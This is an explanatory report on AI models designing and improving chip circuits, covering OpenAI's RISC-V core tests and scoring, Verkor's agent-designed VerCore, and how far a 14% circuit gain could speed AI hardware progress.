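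## What OpenAI's tests on two small processors show

Alongside the AMD results, OpenAI published tests of five of its models on two open-source processors. These tests are the only part of the announcement for which OpenAI described its method, including how it scored the models' versions of the circuits. Anyone can download the originals.

Both designs are processor cores, the units that fetch and run a program's instructions. They use RISC-V, a royalty-free public standard for the instructions a processor can run. PicoRV32 is a small core meant for FPGAs. Ibex is a core for embedded devices, and OpenTitan, an open project that designs security chips, uses it.

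OpenAI gave two tasks to the five models, which ranged from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. In the improvement task, a model received a core's RTL and had to make the core run more instructions per second. In the specification task, it received only written requirements and a template showing how the core connects to the rest of the chip, and had to write the RTL. There were 9,881 scored runs in all, according to *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

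The specification task left the main decisions to the model, including how data move through the core and how many pipeline stages it has. The agents in the University of Tokyo project had more help. Itoh and Kadomoto write that a person proposed directions, such as running instructions out of order, and decided when to stop.

### How OpenAI scored the designs

The number of instructions a core completes per second is the number it completes per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. OpenAI measured instructions per cycle by simulating each new core on programs that the model had not seen, and took the geometric mean of the results. For the clock frequency it used an estimate from Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, as 雷峰网 reports. It then divided the product by the best result observed for that core:

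score = (instructions per cycle × estimated clock frequency) ÷ best result for that core

A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. OpenAI included these zeros when it averaged a model's scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design completes 0.4, 0.5 and 0.625 instructions per cycle on three hidden programs. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, which is 0.5. If the estimated clock frequency is 600 MHz, the core completes 300 million instructions per second. If the best design for that core manages 500 million, this one scores 0.6. Three more runs by the same model might turn out as follows:

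| Run | Instructions per cycle | Clock | Area compared with original | Checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 600 MHz | 3 times | Passed | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 500 MHz | 9 times | Passed | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 550 MHz | 5 times | Failed | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 500 MHz | 20 times | Passed | 0 |

The model's average is 0.375. Run 4 produced the fastest core but exceeded the area limit. If the original core completes one instruction every four cycles at 400 MHz, it would score 0.2 on the same scale.

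The geometric mean stops a model from earning extra credit on a program that already runs well. Doubling the speed of any one of the three programs raises the mean by 26%.

Keeping the programs hidden matters too, because a designer who knows the test can tune the processor or its software to it. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports on Frostbite, a processor that a start-up says its AI agents designed. In tests before manufacture, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a core that runs instructions in order, but 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning.

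A score of 1 marks the best result anyone had seen, not a physical limit. If a later model produced a PicoRV32 25% faster than the current best, every existing score for that core would fall by a fifth. The scores also don't show how much faster the new cores are than the originals, unless OpenAI scores the originals on the same scale.

### Which models did best

OpenAI compared the models at a budget of about 112,000 tokens per run. Tokens are the pieces of words and code that a language model reads and writes, and 112,000 of them are roughly the length of a novel. On the improvement task, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores, and its average on PicoRV32 was about twice GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.1 Sol also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores.

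Chance is unlikely to explain a doubling of the average score. Five models, two cores and two tasks make 20 combinations, so each had about 490 runs, spread over several token budgets. If OpenAI used five budgets and divided the runs evenly, each average came from about 100 runs. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so the standard error of each average would be at most about 0.05. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, would be much larger than that.

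It is less clear whether more designs worked or the working designs were faster. Suppose both models' working designs average 0.6, but 40% of GPT-6 Astra's designs pass the checks and 80% of GPT-6.2 Astra's do. The overall averages are then 0.24 and 0.48. Those averages could also result if both models passed equally often and GPT-6.2 Astra's working designs were twice as fast.

A chip company would value these two improvements differently. If designs are easy to check, the company can run a model ten times and throw away the failures. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would produce at least one working design in more than 99% of such batches, so a higher success rate would add little, and doubling the speed would be worth much more. The success rate becomes important when each check takes hours of computing or an engineer's attention, as it may for a large GPU block.

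All five models scored higher on the specification task than on the improvement task, on both cores. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. Because no run can score more than 1, a model that averages 0.75 passed the checks in at least three-quarters of its runs. It is impressive to write even a small working processor from a description that reliably, using no more text than a novel contains.

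### Why starting from a specification scored higher

The models did better without a working core to start from, which 雷峰网 attributes to the restrictions that an old design imposes. A model that changes the pipeline of an existing core has to keep track of how the core stores its state, executes instructions and controls each step, while a model that starts afresh can arrange all of this for speed. People also sometimes find it easier to rewrite an old program than to modify it.

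OpenAI also pointed out that a new core could leave out features of the original that contributed little to speed in the tests, such as some additional instructions and performance counters, which record events like the number of completed instructions. Leaving these out saves area and may shorten the slowest path, so part of the gap between the tasks may come from comparing a simpler processor with a more complete one.

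The token budget may also have favoured new designs. If it counts what a model reads as well as what it writes, a model improving the old core has to use part of the budget to read it. The models' training data also probably includes many RISC-V processors, since engineers have published many of them. A model that has learned a common fast design can write something similar from a specification, but to improve PicoRV32 it has to work out how to fit the same ideas into the existing code.

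OpenAI's models rewrote existing RTL for AMD, so the improvement task is the closer comparison, and the models scored lower on it. AMD's engineers can't simply let a model leave out features, because software and neighbouring blocks depend on them. The models also couldn't have memorized the internals of AMD's unreleased GPU from public code.

### How far the results carry over to AMD

The largest difference from AMD's task is the area limit. A model could make a core up to 16 times as large without losing any points, and power didn't affect the score. Suppose a model triples a core's speed but makes it ten times as large. Ten copies of the original core would fit in the same area and together do up to ten times the work of one. The larger core would be better for a single program that can't be divided up, but the ten small cores would usually be better for the parallel work that GPUs do.

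AMD's engineers would reject most such trades. They measured PPA, and tripling a block's speed at ten times the area more than triples the product of its area and delay. A model can therefore do very well on OpenAI's test by making trades that would fail AMD's.

PicoRV32 and Ibex could also be made much faster. Their designers built them for small devices, where small size is often more useful than speed. A model could look up standard ways to speed up a processor, such as adding pipeline stages or predicting branches, and use the extra area for them. AMD's engineers have presumably already applied these methods to a flagship GPU block wherever they were worthwhile.

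OpenAI estimated clock speeds before physical design, which can erase part of any gain. The loose area limit makes this problem worse. A core with 16 times the area is four times as wide and four times as tall, so some signals may have to travel four times as far. The estimates may therefore be most inflated for the largest designs. OpenAI has suggested making the omitted features compulsory, tightening the area limit and checking timing after layout. These changes would bring the test much closer to industrial work.

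OpenAI also checked the cores differently from AMD's blocks. A redesigned core takes a different number of cycles to run a program, so OpenAI simulated each core running programs and checked the output. Simulation can miss rare faults, so an occasional faulty core may have received a good score.

Still, the tests make the AMD result more believable, because a model that can reorganize a whole processor and pass the checks can plausibly find a better arrangement for part of a GPU. GPT-6.2 Astra also did much better than GPT-6 Astra at the same budget, which supports the idea that stronger models will find improvements that earlier ones missed. But a model could score 0.75 on Ibex and still be unable to improve a mature AMD block by even 1%.

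These results don't support the claim of a year's progress. OpenAI compared models only with one another, and no engineers worked on the same cores under the same rules.

### Benchmarks from outside OpenAI

Other researchers have been testing language models on hardware design for several years. Two widely used benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, measure the basic skill of turning a specification into working RTL. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) explains why this is harder than completing ordinary software. The model has to get every bit right in every clock cycle and infer details that a plain-language description often leaves out, such as how wide a number is, what happens at reset, and what a block does when a neighbouring block isn't ready.

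Models now do so well on these benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish them well. In 2025, Pinckney and colleagues argued that the older benchmarks were also too narrow to represent real hardware work, and introduced a broader one called CVDP. It has 617 problems that a model answers directly and 166 for agents, which can use tools and make several attempts. A model may have to modify or reuse a circuit, write tests for one, or find a bug.

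When the benchmark came out, the best models had particular trouble with verification if given only one attempt. They struggled to write tests, write the checkers that judge a circuit's output, and fix bugs. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these results are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to what current models can't do.

OpenAI's processor tests largely avoided this difficulty because OpenAI supplied the checks for whether a core worked. The AMD project also avoided much of it because the models could compare each new block with the old one.

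### Verkor's processor

Verkor.io, the chip-design start-up whose founders commented on OpenAI's work for IEEE Spectrum, has taken an AI-designed processor further than OpenAI took its test cores. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the company's system of AI agents designed a RISC-V core called VerCore in 12 hours. The agents used leading general-purpose models, and their only human instructions were a 219-word list of requirements. Verkor has a commercial interest in the result, but the work is independent of OpenAI's tests.

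The requirements called for a processor with five pipeline stages that handled instructions one at a time and in order, ran at 1.6 GHz and took at most 1.5 cycles per instruction. The overall goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, the benchmark the Tokyo researchers also used. The agents could use manuals, programming tools and Spike, a program that simulates how a correct RISC-V processor behaves.

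The agents began by writing a design proposal and tracing instructions through it cycle by cycle. Then they wrote each module with its own tests, put the modules together and compared the core's behaviour with Spike's on a series of programs. In one test, the third value the core stored should have gone into register 2 but went into register 5. The agents found that the core had run the instruction after a jump, which it had already fetched but should have discarded.

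Once the programs ran correctly, the agents used open-source tools to lay out the core and read the timing reports. They completed layouts for several versions, including some that lost one cycle after a taken branch and some that lost two. Losing only one cycle requires more logic in a single stage, which could have forced a slower clock. The agents found that the one-cycle version could still run fast enough, and it performed best. OpenAI's test cores involve the same tradeoff between instructions per cycle and clock speed, but OpenAI judged it from an estimate made before layout.

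| | OpenAI's specification task | VerCore |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Requirements and an interface template | 219 words of requirements, manuals and a simulator |
| Size of the effort | About 112,000 tokens a run in the main comparison | 12 hours |
| Clock speed | Estimated before layout | Calculated after layout |
| Evidence | Averages over many runs | Several versions of one core |

VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the target, and scored 3,261 on the CoreMark benchmark. Krishna and colleagues compare that score with that of an Intel Celeron laptop processor from 2011. Without its caches, the core takes up 2,809 square micrometres, so more than 300 copies would fit in a square millimetre. But the agents designed it for ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers. Tom's Hardware noted in *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word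 spec* that VerCore, like other AI-designed processors at the time, had not been made as a physical chip.

The agents also made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid. One model reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path through the circuit. This confuses hardware with software, since one line of RTL can describe a large multiplier and ten lines can describe a few gates. The model corrected the mistake using the timing reports, but this took extra time and tokens.

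The wording of the requirements strongly affected the designs. Without the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agents sometimes produced a core that handled branches much less efficiently. OpenAI's models similarly left out performance counters. In both cases, the design met the written goal but fell short of what an engineer would have expected.

Some people in the industry objected that the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V cores in training, which would have made VerCore easier to design. VerCore's designers call the objection "specious". But it is a fair objection to any test on such a familiar kind of processor, including OpenAI's.

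Verkor's later work answers it better. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a circuit for TurboQuant, a method Google announced in March 2026 for compressing the data a language model keeps about earlier text. They knew of no existing TurboQuant hardware that a model could have copied. In 80 hours, the improved system designed the circuit, which has 5,129 arithmetic units, and fitted it to an FPGA at 125 MHz. The agents tested it with data from a real language model, but had only enough computing power for a context of 64 tokens, or a few sentences. The agents no longer needed a precise specification, but their designers found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

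The most useful comparison with AMD's project is a much smaller circuit from the same paper, a 32-bit floating-point adder for an FPGA. Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022, sells a mature commercial block that does the same job. The agents' adder reached 896 MHz, a higher clock speed than the Xilinx block, with a similar number of pipeline stages, but it used slightly more of the FPGA's logic.

The agents tested the adder on 918,000 pairs of numbers, a tiny fraction of all possible pairs. Even so, the tokens for this small circuit cost 2.1 times as much as those for the whole VerCore processor, and most of the effort went into testing.

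## What faster circuit design could mean for AI hardware

A company that can improve circuits faster can release its chips sooner, or release better chips on the same schedule. Both benefits will probably be smaller than a 2.4-fold speedup suggests, because improving circuits is only one step in getting an AI chip into a data centre.

### How much time a company could save

OpenAI's Jalapeño went from first RTL to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI plans to begin using it in data centres by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. Manufacturing and testing take up much of those 13 months, and better RTL does little to shorten that work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing for AI, estimates that factories make an AI chip's logic die, which does the computing, about 16 weeks before the chip ships. Packaging, which joins the die to its memory, happens about 8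 weeks before shipment.

A large deployment takes many batches of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that factories can start making a new design within weeks, but would need about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. The paper was written for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

| Step | Time | Basis |
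|---|---|---|
| First RTL to tape-out | 9 months | Jalapeño |
| Tape-out to first planned use | About 13 months | Jalapeño |
| Making the logic die to shipping the chip | About 16 weeks | Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips |
| Packaging to shipping the chip | About 8 weeks | The same estimate |
| Making as many AI chips as already exist | About 12 months | Davidson and colleagues, from Nvidia's sales growth |
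| Building a new chip factory | Years | Davidson and colleagues |

Suppose a chip takes 36 months from first plans to first use, and engineers spend 12 of those months optimizing its circuits. If models cut that step to 5 months, the whole project takes 29 months, or 19% less. Even if that step were instant, the project would still take 24 months.

The 19% figure also holds only if nothing else determines the launch date. Chip teams do many jobs in parallel, and if another team needs 10 of the same 12 months to finish a memory controller, the project gets only 2 months shorter, or about 6%. If the chip depends on a new type of memory that won't be available until month 36, faster circuit design doesn't bring the launch forward.

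Large chip companies usually develop several generations of chips at once. With three teams that each take 36 months, a company can launch a chip every 12 months. If each project took 29 months, the same three teams could launch one about every 10 months. The company could instead keep its yearly launches and start each project seven months later. A later start would help because architects have to guess which AI models people will be running when the chip arrives. OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three publicly available models, none of which existed when design work began in mid-2024.

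AMD seems to have kept its schedule and improved the chip, since it added some of the models' changes to a design it was already about to send for manufacture. An earlier launch could have brought a larger benefit. AMD estimates that the energy efficiency of its AI systems, measured across a whole rack of equipment, will improve 4-fold through 2026. If the starting point is 2024, as it is for AMD's 2030 efficiency goal, efficiency doubles every year. At this pace, a chip that arrives seven months early is about 50% more efficient than competing chips. Cutting an entire chip's power by 14% would let it do only about 16% more work per watt.

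However, much of the yearly improvement comes from new memory, new manufacturing processes and better systems. A chip that arrives seven months early has to use the memory and process available at the time, so its advantage would be well below 50%.

### How large a 14% gain is

If the improved blocks fill 30% of a GPU and each shrinks by 14%, OpenAI's best result, the GPU shrinks by about 4% (0.30 × 14%).

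A smaller logic die is cheaper, but logic dies account for a small part of an AI chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that they made up about 13% of what the four largest American designers spent on components in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 63% for memory and 15% for packaging. If a logic die's cost falls in proportion to its area, making it 4% smaller would cut component costs by about 0.5%.

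The designers could fill the freed space to get more performance from a die of the original size. If the improved blocks are arrays of multipliers, the same 30% of the GPU can hold about 1.16 times as many of them (1 ÷ 0.86). A program that spends all its time on multiplication could then run up to 16% faster. But the additional multipliers would need electricity and a steady supply of data, and many programs would gain much less.

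In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was roughly 6-fold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, sales grow by 14% in about 52 days:

365 × ln(1.14) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 52

If every AI chip on sale suddenly became 14% more powerful, the industry would reach any given level of sales 52 days sooner. With a 4% gain, it would get there about 16 days sooner. But AMD sells only some of the world's AI chips, and it hasn't confirmed that the flagship GPU is an AI chip.

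A faster pace of improvement would matter more than a one-off gain. If models made every AI chip 14% more powerful every five months, on top of the usual improvements, growth would rise from 2.5-fold to about 3.4-fold a year. At 4% every five months, it would rise to about 2.8-fold. Even the smaller increase would matter after a few years. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, and nobody has yet shown a second round of gains on the same AMD blocks.

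Much of the growth in computing power comes from making more chips. For example, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of these shipments doubled, so the average TPU shipped was about 21% more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65). This increase came from Google's shift to more powerful chips.

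Counting arithmetic alone also misses part of the improvement. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Li's index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, a 14% gain takes about 31 days.

A new manufacturing process usually improves a chip more than the AMD rewrites would. Even if AMD's 14% were entirely a reduction in power, it would be only about half of the 25–30% that TSMC advertises for N2. It would also apply to only one block, while a new process benefits most of the logic on the chip. But a new process takes years to develop and requires expensive factories. AMD can also combine the two improvements. A block that uses 14% less power after a rewrite and then 27% less on the new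 process would use 37% less than the original.

### What better RTL cannot supply

AI chips keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the logic die. When a language model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly fetches the model's parameters and stored data about the earlier text from this memory. Suppose that for each token the chip needs 10 milliseconds to fetch the data and 3 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, and that it does both at once. Each token then takes 10 milliseconds, and cutting the arithmetic time by 14%, to about 2.6 milliseconds, would not make the answer arrive sooner.

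Faster arithmetic helps more when the chip is reading a prompt than when it is writing a response, because it can use each parameter it fetches to process many prompt tokens. In its account of Jalapeño, OpenAI likewise says that reading a prompt depends mostly on computing power, while writing the response depends more on how fast data arrive from memory.

HBM is also in short supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major suppliers have effectively sold out and that the industry expects the shortage to last through 2027. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Without more memory, AMD can't sell more GPUs, even if a smaller die lets it make 4% more of them from the same silicon.

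Before the memory shortage, packaging was the main bottleneck. TSMC's process places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity for this was 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. This expansion eased the packaging shortage far more than smaller logic circuits could have, because a smaller logic die saves some space in the package but the memory stacks stay the same size.

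A smaller die helps most when the factories that make advanced logic are running at capacity. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers. They used roughly 400,000 of these wafers that year, so cutting the area of every die by 4% would have saved about 16,000.

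Such savings may soon be worth more. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as AI chips take a larger share of the most advanced capacity. Nvidia's new Rubin generation, for example, uses the 3-nanometre process. If logic runs short before memory, a company with smaller circuits can make more chips than a competitor with the same number of wafers.

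Electricity is a limit too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice as much as New York City uses. If the rewritten blocks draw 30% of a GPU's power and each uses 14% less, the GPU uses about 4% less. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. If all of that power went to the GPUs themselves, the same saving would free about 250 megawatts for other equipment, without a new power station or grid connection. The real figure would be smaller, because some of the power goes to cooling and networking.

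OpenAI could easily use 250 megawatts. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. Customers would therefore buy a few percent more output from the same power and silicon, but it wouldn't close the gap between supply and demand.

### Jalapeño against Nvidia's systems

Jalapeño gives an idea of how much a new chip can gain when its designers can change more than the RTL. OpenAI tested it on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis that measures the whole process of answering a request. It compared the chip with two of Nvidia's systems, GB200 and GB300. These are its results for the amount of work per kilowatt at peak output and for the shortest time to complete a response:

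| AI model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Nvidia, tokens per second per kW | Jalapeño, response time | Nvidia, response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.03 s | 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.65 s | 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.56 s | 5.31 s |

At peak output, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300, and its shortest response times were 1.7 to 3.6 times lower. OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño did about 104 times as much work per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 when both systems produced about 169 tokens a second for each user, the fastest the GB300 could manage. At that speed, the GB300 was operating at about 1% of its peak output. An operator would rarely choose to run it that way, so the peak figures are a better guide to ordinary use.

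OpenAI calculated work per kilowatt from each chip's official power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying that figure by the rating gives work per chip. On GPT-OSS, a Jalapeño chip does about 11% more work than a GB200, but it does 17% less than a GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and 23% less on Kimi. An operator short of electricity should still prefer Jalapeño, while one that can get only a fixed number of chips might not.

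The power ratings may understate Jalapeño's efficiency. It never drew more than 550 watts of sustained power in the tests, and OpenAI gave no matching measurements for Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia's chips drew their full rated power, Jalapeño's lead would be about 27% larger than the table implies.

The circuits that OpenAI's models rewrote can explain only a small part of this lead. The models reduced cell area in the matrix unit by about 10%, so OpenAI could fit at most 1.11 times as many matrix circuits into the same space. Even if this made the entire chip 11% more efficient, the chip's lead on Kimi without the rewrites would still be about 1.35-fold instead of 1.5-fold. The 11% assumption is very generous, since the chip often has to wait for memory.

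Jalapeño also uses a newer manufacturing process and newer memory. Shan and colleagues report that TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the GB200 and GB300 use, under TSMC's older 4NP process. Jalapeño uses HBM4 memory, which SemiAnalysis says makes it comparable with flagship GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia's B300 chip, used in the GB300, has the earlier HBM3E.

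OpenAI attributes the gains to designing the chip, memory, network and software together around language models. The chip can keep a model's working data close to the circuits that need it, and many chips can share one large network, which reduces the time spent moving data. Engineers and architects made most of these choices before any model rewrote a multiplier. OpenAI's models also wrote software for the finished chip, which may have improved the benchmark results more than their circuits did.

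SemiAnalysis sees Jalapeño's short development time as evidence that AI is accelerating chip design, but it also credits OpenAI's spending, pragmatic design decisions and the quality of its team. Jalapeño's lead may be brief, because OpenAI compared it with systems already on the market, and Epoch AI noted in October that Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin.

Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and other suppliers because it didn't design Jalapeño to train new models. Richard Ho told Axios that OpenAI would need a lot of computing power and that Jalapeño, Nvidia and AMD were all part of it.

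### The feedback argument

OpenAI opened its November announcement by saying that its models "are quickly improving the chips that power AI". Better chips let a company train and run better models, which may then design still better chips. If each round makes the next one faster, small improvements could build up into very rapid progress.

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops of this kind. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data that produce AI systems. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems improve the quality of chips. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories and chips. The AMD project covers only a small part of the chip-technology loop. The full loop includes all the intellectual work done by chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

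When AI systems research the chips they run on, whether progress accelerates depends on how much better chips become each time the total amount of research doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and take 12 months to double all the chip research done so far. If this makes chips four times as good, they can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but four times as many researchers finish it in 6 months, and the one after that takes 3 months. If the first doubling makes chips only 1.4 times as good, the next one takes about 17 months, and progress slows.

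Progress accelerates if doubling the research makes chips more than twice as good. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of spending on hardware research has historically coincided with about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys, a 32-fold improvement. They expect a smaller effect in future, because AI systems can do the thinking but can't supply the laboratories, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. Even so, they estimate a probability of about 65% that the chip-technology loop could accelerate on its own, and about 75% that it could in combination with the software loop.

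These probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so Davidson and colleagues consider the true likelihood lower. They describe their companion paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), as a rough research note and have less confidence in its methods and conclusions.

The historical figure is also a poor guide to what rewriting RTL can achieve, because it reflects the work of the entire industry, including decades of shrinking transistors. A multiplier needs some minimum amount of logic, and as designers approach it, further research on the same circuit brings smaller gains. Davidson and colleagues think chips could improve about 100-fold within the current technology, and about a million-fold if engineers came close to a physical limit on the energy that ordinary computation needs. A 100-fold improvement would take 35 successive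 gains of 14% on the whole chip, or almost 15 years at one gain every five months.

Manufacturing and installing enough new chips also slows the loop. In the example above, the rounds of research took 12, 6 and 3 months. If this work adds 12 months to each round, the rounds take 24, 18 and 15 months. They still get shorter, but none can take less than a year until manufacturing speeds up.

Jalapeño's first round was slower than that. OpenAI began using its models on the design in early 2025, and the chips are due to go into use in data centres at the end of 2026, nearly two years later. In that time, OpenAI moved from GPT-4o to the GPT-6 generation without any Jalapeño chips running in data centres. If AMD's recent design takes as long as Jalapeño did to get from tape-out to first use, its chips will reach customers around the end of 2027.

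### Whether factories and organizations set the pace

This example supports the view that physical steps will limit how fast AI can improve its own hardware. Design software can evaluate a new multiplier in minutes, but a factory takes months to make one. The current memory shortage is further evidence, because it persists even though customers are willing to pay for new production lines. More design ideas would do little to open those lines sooner.

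Organizations can be just as slow. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip research later than software research, partly because chip researchers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship. An AI company can't easily get training data on skills that nobody has written down. Human review also takes time, and it had become the main bottleneck in Verkor's TurboQuant project. A company can hire more reviewers or let the agents make more decisions, but it will want to see several successful chips first.

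Customers also need good software to benefit from a better GPU. SemiAnalysis has criticized AMD for giving its software teams too few GPUs for development and automated testing. AMD has the GPUs and presumably knows how to test software, so the problem is how its managers allocate them. Faster circuit design doesn't help with that, although AI agents might eventually do some of the testing.

Davidson and colleagues have several replies to the argument from delays. They expect AI systems to automate the fastest steps first and then use that progress to shorten the slower ones, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories. They also think the slowest kinds of research, such as basic materials science, contribute relatively little to progress in chips. And by giving its most important training runs a larger share of the first new chips, a company can avoid waiting a year for enough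 of them to match the world's existing stock.

In their "rapid" scenario, software improvements alone produce far more capable AI within months, and that AI then removes many of the delays in making chips. In their "gradual" scenario, improvements in software and chip technology aren't enough to make progress accelerate, so rapid growth has to wait until robots can build factories. They consider both scenarios fairly plausible.

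These replies are reasonable, but they concern what much stronger AI might do later. So far, nobody has shown that AI has shortened the 16 weeks between making a die and shipping a finished chip, or the years it takes to build a factory. The AMD project fits one of their predictions. They expected AI developers to turn to chip design that doesn't require factory changes when software gains began to run out, because it has the next-shortest delays. OpenAI has started earlier than that, while its software is still improving quickly.

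The value of a faster chip to AI also depends on how much of AI's progress comes from hardware. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues cited Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms made the same computing power about 3 times as effective each year. Together, these increase effective computing power about 12.6-fold a year. At that pace, a 14% gain in computing power is worth about 19 days of progress, and a 4% gain about 6 days. If algorithms are now improving faster, the gains are worth fewer days.

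A GPU that is 4% or even 14% better therefore contributes little to the next model directly. But more computing power also helps indirectly, because researchers have to train many small models to learn which ideas for better algorithms work. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 such experiments a month, and one in 500 leads to a useful improvement. If its chips become 4% faster, it can run 40 more experiments a month and find about one more improvement a year.
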